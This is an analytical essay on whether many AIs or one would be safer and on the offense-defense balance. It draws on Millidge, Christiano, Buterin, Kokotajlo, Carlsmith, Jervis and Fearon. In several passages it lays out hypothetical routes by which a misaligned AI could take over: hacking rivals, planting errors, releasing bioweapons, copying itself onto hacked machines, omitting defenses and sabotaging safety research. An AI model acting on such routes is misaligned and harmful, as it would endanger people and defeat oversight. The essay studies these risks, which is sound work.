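The chance that enough AIs are aligned depends heavily on the size of that critical mass. The table gives this chance, assuming that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'.

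| Aligned share needed to protect people | One AI | 20 AIs | 100 AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% | 55% |
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 0.2% |

If a small aligned minority can protect people, a large population is much safer than a single AI. If a fifth of the AIs must be aligned, a population of 100 is almost certain to fail, and people would be safer with a single AI. The offense-defense balance largely determines which row of the table applies. A few aligned AIs might be enough when defense is strong, but even a large majority might not be when offense is strong. If shared training made all the AIs alike, every figure in the table would be 10 percent.

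Long wars among AIs could also make a single AI safer than many, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose a world of many AIs has a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic war each year and no other risks. If a single AI has a 90 percent chance of being misaligned, the cumulative risk of war would take about 230 years to reach that level. But if better methods gave each AI an 80 percent chance of being aligned, the risk from a single AI would be only 20 percent, and the cumulative risk of war would exceed that after about 22 years. The case for many AIs therefore weakens as alignment methods improve.

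In this comparison, "aligned" means sharing humanity's values. If a single AI merely obeyed a dictator, most people would have no protection from either.

### Could a balance among many AIs last?

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge leans toward expecting a fairly stable group of rival AIs instead of a single winner. He argues that one AI can pull far ahead only if the time it takes to double its capabilities through self-improvement is much shorter than its lead. An AI with a three-month lead would be eight times as capable as its closest rival if its capabilities doubled every month, but only 1.4 times as capable if they doubled every six months.

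In January 2026, Millidge estimated that training a successor model takes three to six months, which would allow very few rounds of improvement in a close race. He also suspects that self-improvement has diminishing returns, because each gain in training takes far more resources than the last. But he holds this view weakly. An AI might learn new skills without being retrained, as people do, or quickly improve the software around its model.

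The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks the quickest way would be to hack competing companies and delete their models or plant hard-to-find errors. He suspects a superintelligence would be very good at hacking, although he believes hacking generally favors defenders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein start from the view that it favors attackers. A biological attack on rival companies' employees might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning political power or buying up most of the world's computing power would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

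Even without a sudden attack, the leader might use its extra resources to grow faster until nobody could resist it. Millidge argues that weaker AIs would see this coming and unite. His December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, distinguished between being more powerful than any single rival and being more powerful than all rivals combined. If one AI has 30 percent of all resources and four others share the remaining 70 percent, it may be able to defeat each of them separately but not all of them together.

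The lag-attack-defense model leaves out such coalitions, which are a good reason to doubt that a small lead would be decisive. But a coalition takes time to form, so it would be little use against an attack that disables everyone within days. Millidge bases part of his argument on multiplayer strategy games such as Civilization, where players regularly unite against the strongest. He concedes that such alliances form more easily in games than they have in history, because players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning.

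The main benefit of a lasting balance for people is that they could learn from mistakes. If the first AI turned out to be misaligned, developers could do better with the next. Millidge thinks other AIs could contain a rogue one as long as enough of them were aligned and attack did not have a strong advantage over defense.

Competition might gradually undo this protection. Suppose half of all resources belong to AIs that help people and grow by 9 percent a year, while the other half belong to AIs that spend everything on expansion and grow by 10 percent. After a century, the helpful AIs would have only about 29 percent of resources. One reply to Millidge's talk also pointed out that coalitions might not include people. Millidge concedes that cooperating AIs might eventually merge into a single mind, and he doubts that the world could then return to having many minds.

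Preventing a takeover also has a drawback, Millidge notes, because defenses that stop a misaligned AI from disabling its rivals would stop an aligned one from disabling misaligned rivals too. If a single winner would probably be bad, a company that cannot come first still has a reason to race, because staying close behind gives the leader less time to attack. But racing leaves developers less time to make their own AIs safe.

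## Can aligned AIs protect people from misaligned ones?

If the leading company's AI is misaligned, a company close behind can protect people from it only if its own AI is aligned and strong enough to hold off the leading one. One reason for hope is that an aligned AI can do most of the things a misaligned AI can do to gain power.

### Copying the other side's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this idea more precise. Suppose misaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, while people and their aligned AIs control the rest. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the misaligned AIs. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the misaligned AIs, then each group should do as well as they do on average, and people should keep 99 percent of the total. Christiano credits this argument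 to Jessica Taylor.

Whether aligned AIs can protect people from misaligned ones depends on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence." The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. "Stealing" here means copying. If a misaligned AI gets rich by running factories, an aligned AI can run factories too and pay the profits to its owner.

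A majority also has options that a minority lacks. Working only with those who share your goals is more useful when there are more of them. Christiano notes that a large majority may not need to copy a harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented on the post that if people had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and weren't fighting each other, they would probably keep their share. He was less sure how they would reach that position. In the futures he usually worries about, developers fail to solve alignment and deploy their AIs anyway, so misaligned AIs end up with most of the resources.

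### What people can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers alignment the most important. If developers can build very capable AIs but can't align them, building one is a good strategy only for someone whose goals happen to match the AI's.

Several other failures arise because people have more to protect than misaligned AIs do. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. Releasing a plague in return would not protect anybody, so an aligned AI would need to threaten something its opponent valued, such as the opponent's data centers. This might not work if the opponent had backups. Christiano points out that the asymmetry could also favor people, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure.

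Threats can give a small minority far more than its share. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 percent of agents want one thing and 1 percent want another, and the minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't make the same threat, because nobody would believe it would destroy its own 99 percent over the remaining 1 percent. If the majority values shares in proportion to their size, it should refuse as long as the minority is less than about 49 percent likely to carry out the threat. But if the likelihood is close to that, refusing means an almost even chance of losing everything.

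If an AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can also redirect it by persuading the owner to want something else. Owners could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano doubts that people would accept this.

People also want to enjoy their resources now. If misaligned AIs have 1 percent of resources and use all of them to gain influence, while people use only a tenth of theirs, the AIs' share of influence rises to about 9 percent. Christiano thinks a majority might recover some of the lost influence, for example by taxing those who save.

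Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, argued that an AI that defers to its owner will inherit the owner's mistakes and may be unable to use a strategy too complicated for the owner to understand. Christiano replied that he was imagining broader instructions than "start a car company." An owner could ask the AI to make money and ensure that the owner stayed in control of it.

Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to be useful for planning. His conclusion is more convincing for competition over wealth than for mass destruction, because people can match a rival's factories by building their own, but they need effective defenses to survive a plague.

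### Buterin's case for defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, believes that such defenses are possible. His essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) responds to the version of the AI 2027 scenario in which everyone dies. In that version, an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, which spread unnoticed until a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the few survivors.

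Buterin objects that this scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers but leaves everyone else's defenses roughly the same, even though it also predicts cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

For airborne disease, he estimates that filtration, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could reduce transmission by a factor of four. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected could reduce it by another factor of three, and modestly strengthening the immune system by a further 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune, so this would bring the number down to one or fewer, and outbreaks would stop growing. Machines that read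 the genetic sequences of unfamiliar viruses in the air might also detect a weapon designed to spread quietly.

These figures are rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone adopts the measures. With a tenfold reduction, the low end of Buterin's range, measles would still spread. If half of all transmission happened in unprotected buildings, perfect protection everywhere else would only halve the total.

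Buterin thinks a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and he accepts that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones. But an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking.

Buterin's defenses against disease work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local authorities responsible for physical security, cannot hack everyone's defenses at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need defenses. He thinks the first condition depends on whether governments all rely on one contractor or use locally developed and open-source systems, which they have yet to decide.

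Buterin expects defenders to eventually win against hackers. If only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would discover many flaws, but developers with similar tools could find those flaws before releasing their software. This resembles the far end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where defenders have found nearly every flaw. Buterin expects bugs to persist in unimportant programs and in software whose intended behavior is hard to specify. He doesn't think either exception covers the systems that keep people alive, though he admits he is more optimistic than most experts. He also wants manufacturers to design critical hardware so that others can verify it.

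He proposes countering persuasion by giving people AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of an analyst only slightly less intelligent than the persuader. Getting these AIs to everyone quickly would be hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make the most important decisions.

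Buterin summarizes his approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves." Bostrom's panopticon is an example of the second, and Buterin worries that a powerful AI could take over such a system and use it to attack. Air filters and secure software would be harder to turn against the people they protect. He still favors slowing the development of superintelligence, partly to leave more time to install these defenses.

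### Would the defenses work?

Demski replied that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any humans could describe in advance. This is a serious problem for a defense that works only against known attacks. It matters less for a filter that removes airborne particles, which can stop a virus nobody has seen before, although no one can test a defense against a weapon that no one has imagined.

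Kokotajlo accepted that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared carefully. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, because the stronger AI could think of something its rival had missed or sabotage the rival's preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than that.

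Davidson answered that a six-month delay seems fine if both a takeover and the spread of new physical infrastructure take years. Whether he is right depends on how long each side needs to build. Suppose an attacker needs 36 months to build factories and robots, and a defender who starts six months later needs 24 months to prepare. The defense will be ready at month 30, six months before the attacker. If both sides need 36 months, the defense will be six months late. Slow construction would also do little to delay an attack that used existing laboratories. But people could start installing filters and lamps before anyone builds a superintelligence, which would give the defense a head start.

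Kokotajlo also distinguished between surviving a surprise attack and winning the war that might follow. France might have a power grid that no AI can hack and still lose to a huge army of robots built in the United States and China. This objection concerns the balance of power more than the offense-defense balance, since an attacker with ten times the defender's forces can succeed even if conquest takes three times as many.

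He agreed that armor is better than hunting when people have the choice, but they often don't. Society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, since it can't give everyone effective body armor. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are aligned. The comparison with murder supports this, because hunting criminals works only if the police are stronger than the criminals.

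### Who would control the best AIs?

Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree less about attack and defense than they seem to. Buterin says defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Kokotajlo expects roughly that situation. He imagines the leading companies absorbing their rivals or driving them out of business in 2028, so misaligned AIs develop almost all the new technology.

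As Kokotajlo interprets his own scenario, nobody could supply Buterin's loyal AI analysts, because people never learn to make AIs loyal to anyone. The leading American company mistakenly believes it has learned how. The Chinese company's AI might be capable enough to help, but it is also misaligned, and American leaders would not trust it anyway.

The leading AIs would also build the defenses, and could leave out the few defenses that might stop them. Kokotajlo thinks this would raise little suspicion, because experts would disagree about which projects were crucial. Buterin's proposals therefore need at least one capable developer outside the misaligned AIs' control. Demski thinks the proposals need a world with far more independent AIs than *AI 2027* predicts, and adding companies might not be enough to create one.

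Finnveden doubts that city police forces could together resist the AI that ran the national military, even if each force used a different AI. A government could instead buy AIs from several companies for different military units. This would not help if the AIs all turned out to be misaligned and worked together, which Finnveden thinks becomes very hard to prevent as AIs grow more capable.

Davidson was more hopeful, concluding that if an aligned AI can defend people while six months behind a misaligned one, it may be enough for one company to solve alignment, even if the others fail. He counts this as a reason not to combine all AGI development in a single project, because nobody could oppose that project's AI if the project failed to align it.

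Yudkowsky's objection would apply even if defense took few resources and several companies had aligned AIs. He asked why, before chatbots started causing delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. His example shows that people can fail to prepare for a danger even when no AI is sabotaging them.

### Defenders have to obey the law

An aligned AI answers to people who are bound by the law. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) consider this a major disadvantage for defenders. A misaligned AI can copy itself onto hacked computers and steal money to hire people, but a law-abiding AI can't break into those computers to remove the copies.

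A defensive AI's powers depend on the kind of organization that runs it. A private security company can guard its clients' systems but can do little outside them. Police have wider powers, but can generally use them only after somebody has broken the law, and only within their own country. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war. Otto and SammyDMartin also imagine an AI that takes over the functions of a state. That AI would face the fewest legal limits, but people would have to trust it with the kind of power they feared an attacker might seize.

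Even police might have no grounds to intervene if an AI gained power legally, for example by persuading people to give it more and more responsibility. The AI's owner could agree to shut it down, but might not believe it was dangerous, or might want it to take over.

Defenders also have advantages because they can raise money openly, employ large numbers of people, address the public with some credibility and work with the authorities. A defender might be able to ask a cloud company to disconnect a suspicious customer, while an attacker would have to hack or deceive the company to get its help. These advantages are greatest when defenders have time to use them.

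Governments could give defensive AIs more freedom in advance, but this has drawbacks. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that an AI protecting sensitive networks might need direct access to them and permission to act without human approval. An AI that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages. Buterin's approach avoids some of these problems. A program that checks messages on its owner's phone doesn't have to send them to anyone, and people can install air filters without police powers.

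### Using the time before others catch up

Defenders may also see dangerous abilities first. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of making AI training more efficient. The "access effect" lets more people train a model of a given quality as the cost falls. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The "performance effect" means that the biggest spenders can train better models with the same money. These spenders will usually be the first to build a model that can, say, find serious software flaws, and others will be able to do so later.

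That interval gives leading developers a chance to prepare. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and costs fall as fast as they did for image classification, a group with $5 million could train a model with the same ability about four years later. By then, the leading developer could have used its model to find and fix many of the flaws that the group's model would look for. It would probably also have better models and enough computing power to run many more copies than the group could.

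The interval could be much shorter in practice. Thieves might steal the model, or its developer might publish the weights. A rich state could match the leader long before a small group could, and developers may not notice everything their models can do before releasing them. Having a more capable model also doesn't guarantee a defense. Pilz and colleagues warn that even an excellent protein-modeling program might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker program.

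The argument is mainly about human misuse, and it is weaker if the leading models are misaligned. Developers would find it hard to use such models for defense. If they slowed down to make their models safe, less careful competitors could catch up. Refusing to deploy an uncontrollable AI would help for a while, but falling costs would eventually let somebody else build one.

This leads to different advice about publishing model weights. Pilz and colleagues want developers to share powerful models only with responsible researchers, since publication ends the leaders' head start at once and can't be reversed. Buterin thinks opposing open models becomes more dangerous if safety depends on a balance of power, and Kokotajlo agrees. Restricting access makes most sense if the leading developers are trustworthy and in control of their AIs. If they aren't, outsiders may need strong models to resist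 those developers or their AIs.

### Can safety work keep up?

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith proposes using advanced AIs to make the world and later AIs safer. Advanced AIs could secure software, watch for rogue AIs and develop countermeasures to biological weapons. By competing in the economy, they could also make it harder for a rogue AI to gain a large share of money and influence. But Carlsmith most emphasizes AIs that do alignment research. His proposal is mainly about alignment, unlike Buterin's program, which covers many dangers besides AI.

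He describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AIs help developers build more capable AIs. In the other, they help people control more capable AIs safely. Suppose the best AIs today are half as capable as the most powerful ones people could control. If AI capabilities double every six months and the level people can control doubles every nine, the AIs will pass that level in 18 months. A six-month pause in capabilities would delay this until month 36 if safety work continued at the same rate. That assumption is optimistic, because researchers wouldn't have better AIs to help them during the pause.

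Carlsmith thinks the best time to slow AI development may be in a "sweet spot," when AIs are capable enough to improve safety dramatically but can't yet overpower humanity. Better defenses would widen it by raising how capable an AI must be to take over. He is not sure the sweet spot exists or would last long enough to be useful. AIs able to do safety research might already be too dangerous, or might sabotage that research while helping with everything else. People might also be unable to tell whether the research was any good. He discusses ways of slowing down in a later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

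Speeding up defensive technology may also carry risks. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that people worried about catastrophes put too much effort into such technology and too little into political institutions that can investigate threats, stop them and maintain good relations with allies. It also argues that some of the proposed defenses probably wouldn't do much to stop great powers from using dangerous technologies.

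## Rival aligned AIs: fear, first strikes and deterrence

Even if safety work does keep up and every AI does what its owner wants, the owners may still be enemies. Each would have a very capable assistant for finding targets, designing weapons and planning wars. Their governments could all prefer peace and end up fighting anyway, because each fears what the others will do.

### The security dilemma

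In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains this fear with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit. But if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. A hunter who doubts the others should go after a rabbit too. If he voices his doubts, the others will trust him less, which gives him even more reason to leave. For states, catching the stag is like disarming together, and chasing a rabbit is like keeping their weapons.

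Trust becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a rabbit is worth 3. A hunter should stay only if he is at least 75 percent sure that everyone else will. He should stay with one partner who is 95 percent reliable, but not with nine such partners, because the chance that all nine stay is only 63 percent.

States have further problems that the hunters don't. A government cannot bind its successors, so a friendly neighbor may become hostile. States also try to control land and sea routes outside their borders to protect what they already have. Jervis thinks this partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War.

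In a security dilemma, one state becomes safer at the expense of another. Bars on a window don't threaten the neighbors, but the navy that Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid coasts and cut other countries off from their colonies. When Germany built a strong navy before the First World War, Britain saw it as a weapon of attack, and often overlooked how threatening its own fleet looked to Germans. An AI that searches software for flaws could create the same problem, since a government that uses it to protect its own power grid may also learn how to shut down a rival's.

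The dilemma is worst for states that could not survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, the sea protected Britain, so it could wait to see whether trouble on the Continent became serious. Austria, with strong powers on its borders, felt it had to act early, even inside other countries. Faster and more destructive attacks would put more states in Austria's position.

Jervis separates two ways in which offense can have the advantage. One is that a dollar spent on attack takes more than a dollar to offset, which encourages arms races. Suppose a state adds $100 million to its forces. If its rival can restore its own security with half as much, the rival adds $50 million, the first state answers with $25 million, and so on, and the whole race costs less than $200 million. If each response instead has to be one and a half times as large as the last, the race has no natural end.

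The other is a first-strike advantage, which makes a crisis dangerous. In 1914, leaders on both sides believed whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilization, and each knew the other believed it too. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders an enormous advantage. Jervis points out that if they had known this, the armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. The navies did know that mines, submarines and coastal guns protected ports, and they prepared to defend themselves.

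### When striking first looks safe

Bostrom calls the most extreme version of this problem a Type-2a vulnerability. It exists when some technology gives powerful actors the ability to devastate civilization and, in the semi-anarchic default condition, incentives to do so. The weapons could stay in the hands of a few governments, and the ordinary wish not to be attacked would be enough reason to use them, whereas the danger from easy nukes comes from a few people with very unusual motives. Eliminating every fanatic or training AIs to refuse terrorists' requests would not remove this danger.

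His example is a Cold War that went differently. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a fairly secure second-strike capability, meaning it could retaliate after absorbing an attack. Before that, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines did the most to make retaliation secure, because an attacker could not expect to find them all. Among the alternatives, keeping bombers in the air around the clock was expensive and made accidents more likely, and a state that built enough hardened missile silos to feel safe might also have enough missiles to destroy the other side's.

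Bostrom then imagines that submarines are easy to track and nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a wider area. Missile launches are also hard to detect, so neither side can fire back before the enemy's missiles land. Whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed, or would at least believe so, since war planners at the time largely ignored the possibility of nuclear winter. Two governments that wanted only to survive might then each decide to attack.

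AI might bring the real world closer to this one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list several "superweapons" that could undermine nuclear retaliation, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, AIs that locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defense good enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. None of these requires a misaligned AI, since a loyal one would build them if its owner asked.

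A state might also devastate civilization by accident while trying to stay ahead. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had found a 1 percent chance that it would, and needed ten more years to be sure. They might have gone ahead with the test for fear that Germany would not wait. A government could take the same gamble with a poorly understood weapon that its AI had designed.

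### Herd's argument

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay by Seth Herd, applies this fear to a world in which more and more people own an obedient AGI. The argument has five steps:

1. The first AGIs will follow their owners' orders.
2. No owner will use an AGI to stop everyone else from building one.
3. AGIs that can improve themselves will therefore spread.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win.
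5. Sooner or later, somebody will attack.

The first step rests on the ideas that an AI that follows instructions is easier to build than one with good values of its own, and that people who run AGI projects like power. One commenter answered that the owner of an instruction-following AI could tell it to do the right thing. That might work, but only if the owner is willing to give that order and accept the result.

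The second step assumes fairly slow progress. An early AGI couldn't disable all the world's advanced chips at once. It would have to hack rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which might fail or set off a nuclear war. Its owners might not dare to try. Herd supports the fourth step by arguing that a later AGI could work from hidden factories and improve itself until it found a weapon that would get past its rivals' defenses.

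A commenter objected that the second and fourth steps contradict each other. If the first attack wins, the first AGI can stop the others, so stopping them isn't that difficult. One answer was that an attack might succeed but be so bloody and dangerous that owners would put it off. This resolves the contradiction, but the argument then works only if attacking becomes easier over time or some later owner is more ruthless than the first. Both are plausible, since AGIs that improve themselves would become better at attacking, and a larger group of owners is more likely to include a ruthless one.

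Another commenter doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology. If so, the argument is mostly a reason to worry about engineered disease. A third pointed out that every leader would have a superhuman adviser, which could warn that a fight would be disastrous and suggest a way to cooperate. Good advice would prevent wars that start from a miscalculation. It would help less if attacking first really were an owner's safest choice, because an honest adviser would have to say so.

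Herd concluded after the discussion that people might survive for a while if only a handful of governments controlled superintelligences, but not indefinitely. The risk rises sharply with the number of owners. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering an attack in a given year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one attack in 50 years is 36 percent with nine owners and 99 percent with a hundred. Herd hopes that the first leaders to talk to a superhuman AGI will find the danger obvious, halt further development everywhere and share the benefits. That would be a form of the monopoly that some people propose for a vulnerable world.

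### Why rivals who would both lose might still fight

Neither Herd's argument nor the security dilemma explains why the two sides don't make a deal, given that war destroys things they could have divided between them. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each would lose 10 by fighting, and the stronger has an 80 percent chance of winning. On average, a war would leave the stronger state with 80 − 10 = 70 and the weaker with 20 − 10 = 10. Any agreement that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 is better for both than fighting.

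Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that most explanations of war fail because they leave out what prevents states from reaching an agreement that both would prefer to fighting. He applies this criticism to the usual account of the security dilemma. If two states are like Rousseau's hunters, and neither wants to attack unless the other does, they should be able to solve the problem by talking. He finds two explanations that work for rational states. Each state may have reason to hide what it knows about its own strength or determination, or the states may be unable to make promises that they can rely on each other to keep. States may also fight over something that seems impossible to divide, but Powell (2006) argues that these are cases of unreliable promises.

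The war between Japan and Russia in 1904 shows how secrets can prevent a deal. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought his side had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It could not convince Russia by announcing this, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

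AI could make such misjudgments more common. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, notes that satellites can show how many tanks a country has and roughly how large its data centers are, but not which algorithms it is running. Developers may also keep their best models to themselves for longer. And if a state's AI found a way into a rival's missile controls, the state could not prove it without showing the rival what to fix.

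Two sides that can't trust each other's promises can go to war even if neither has any secrets. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely much on the other's promise not to shoot, and trusting it wrongly would be fatal.

He uses a simple condition to show when peace is possible between two states, A and B:

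p₁ − c_A < p₂ + c_B

Here p₁ is A's chance of winning if it strikes first, p₂ is its chance if B strikes first, and c_A and c_B are the costs of war to A and B, as shares of the stakes. The left side is the smallest share that keeps A from attacking. The right side is the largest share A can have without B attacking. The table shows what happens if the two states are equally strong and war costs each 15 percent of the stakes.

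| Chance that whoever strikes first wins | Smallest share each state will accept | Shares A can have in peace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 35% to 65% |
| 60% | 45% | 45% to 55% |
| 70% | 55% | none |

In the last row, both states would still prefer an even split to a war, but each would do even better by breaking the agreement and attacking first. Fearon doubts that many wars start in quite this way. The leaders of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to leave less room for compromise, which makes secrets and other problems more likely to prevent a deal. AI may be different because it could create a large first-strike advantage within months, before anyone had experience of living with one.

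Promises are also unreliable when one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose again that the stakes are 100 and war costs each side 10. Today each state has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from a war. Next year one of them will have a superintelligence and a 90 percent chance of winning. Its rival could then expect nothing from a war, so it would have to accept whatever it was offered. A permanent even split would give each state 50. But the rising state cannot stop its future leaders from demanding more, so its rival does better by attacking now, when it can expect 40.

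In Fearon's account, a state whose rival is growing stronger fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. German leaders worried about Russia in this way before 1914. One remedy is for the rising state to hand over part of the source of its strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others take territory to balance their own gains. A government ahead in AI could in principle give its rivals chips or copies of its best models.

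### Could AI make promises easier to keep?

Countries keep treaties today partly because breaking them has consequences, such as lost trade and fewer allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50 percent chance that, if only one country develops superintelligence, it will gain a decisive advantage over all others. No one could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so others would have to rely on its goodwill. The essay proposes two ways AI might help.

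Better lie detection could show whether leaders intended to keep an agreement when they signed it. This would help against deliberate deception, but Jervis's point about successors still applies, because an honest leader may change her mind or lose an election.

A country could also train its superintelligence to refuse to help it dominate other countries. It would deliberately give up full obedience from its AI so that others had less reason to attack. But it would be hard to prove that the refusal would last. A commenter on Herd's essay noted that people can easily remove such restraints from today's open models without making them much less capable. Rivals would have to check the model and make sure that nobody retrained it or kept a second model without the restraint.

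AI inspectors might do some of this checking without exposing other secrets. For example, an inspector that both governments trusted could examine a data center, report only whether a banned training run was in progress, and erase its memory. Both sides would still have to agree on who should build the inspector. More openness can also backfire, as acknowledged in the essay on competition, because a government that learns how far behind it is may become more willing to attack.

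Verification can help only if it is working before one side pulls far ahead, because a country that already has a decisive advantage has little reason to let inspectors in.

### Is a stronger offense always worse?

Most of this suggests that people should want the strongest possible defense. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, agree that a strong defense is best, but argue that a very strong offense can be better than an even balance. In their model, two identical states decide how much to spend on weapons and whether to attack. The loser of a war disappears, and the winner takes everything and no longer needs an army. As the balance shifts from defense to offense, the states' welfare falls and then rises again.

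If defense has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack, so states stay at peace and spend little. As offense becomes stronger, deterrence takes more weapons. Extra weapons make the most difference to who wins when neither offense nor defense has an advantage, so states that go to war then arm most heavily. Once offense has a very large advantage, attacking first matters more than having a bigger army, and spending falls again.

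Wars also become shorter. In the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which either decides the war or ends in stalemate. If offense has an advantage of m to one, each operation has a 1 / (m + 1) chance of stalemate, which gives the following expected lengths.

| Balance | Chance that an operation ends in stalemate | Expected operations in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Defense favored 10 to 1 | 91% | 11 |
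| Even | 50% | 2 |
| Offense favored 10 to 1 | 9% | 1.1 |

Wars would be longest when defense is strongest, but states seldom start them in those conditions. Bressler and colleagues use the unification of China as an example of the opposite case, where attack has the advantage. After more than 250 years of fighting among separate states, better siege weapons and larger professional armies helped the ruler of Qin conquer his rivals in nine years. Bressler and colleagues also warn that leaders often expect quick victories and get long wars, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980.

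The model counts only what happens to the two states, so it omits the harm a nuclear war would do to other countries, as Bressler and colleagues say. Including bystanders changes the result. Suppose each operation kills one million people in neutral countries. Moving from an even balance to a ten-to-one advantage for offense reduces these expected deaths from 2 million to 1.1 million per war, because the war is shorter. If instead the opening attack releases a disease that kills a billion people in neutral countries, and later operations add little, a shorter war saves almost nobody. Bystanders' safety then depends mainly on whether a war starts, and a stronger offense makes that more likely, so for them the curve falls and does not recover.

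The benefits of a quick victory also depend on there being only two states. If ten others remain, the winner has to keep its army, and may have frightened the others into attacking. It would have to conquer everyone to end the arms race. Bressler and colleagues don't recommend this, partly because oceans and mountains make it hard to conquer distant countries. But oceans give little protection against hacking or disease. A single ruler would also bring the same dangers as a monopoly on advanced AI.

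In the same model, if a war would be so destructive that even a state certain to win would be better off at peace, neither side attacks, no matter how strong offense is. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created it for much of the world. AI could then favor attackers without causing wars between nuclear powers. This holds only as long as the attacker expects to suffer too, which it would not if its first strike could destroy all the victim's weapons.

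### What second-strike capability does

Jervis calls the uselessness of nuclear attack a triumph "not of the offense, but of deterrence." Secure retaliation has many of the same effects as a strong defense. In 1978, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than 1 percent of its national income. Both sides can have this security at the same time, and neither gains by striking first in a crisis. If one side spends more on first-strike weapons, the other can protect its own forces for much less.

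Deterrence depends on some weapons surviving a first strike. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines, any one of which could destroy many cities. If an attacker has an independent 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one, there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one will survive, and few leaders would accept that risk. If the attacker's chance rises to 99 percent, the chance of a survivor falls to about 10 percent. It would be lower still if a single AI tracking method worked either on all the submarines or on none, and building more of them would then add no protection.

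The attacker could rarely be sure that such a method would work in a real war, which is a reason for it to be cautious. But the country with the submarines could not rule out that it would work, so its leaders might let a faster AI decide whether to launch, or plan to fire at the first sign of an attack. An AI that perfectly obeyed an order to fire at any such sign could start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

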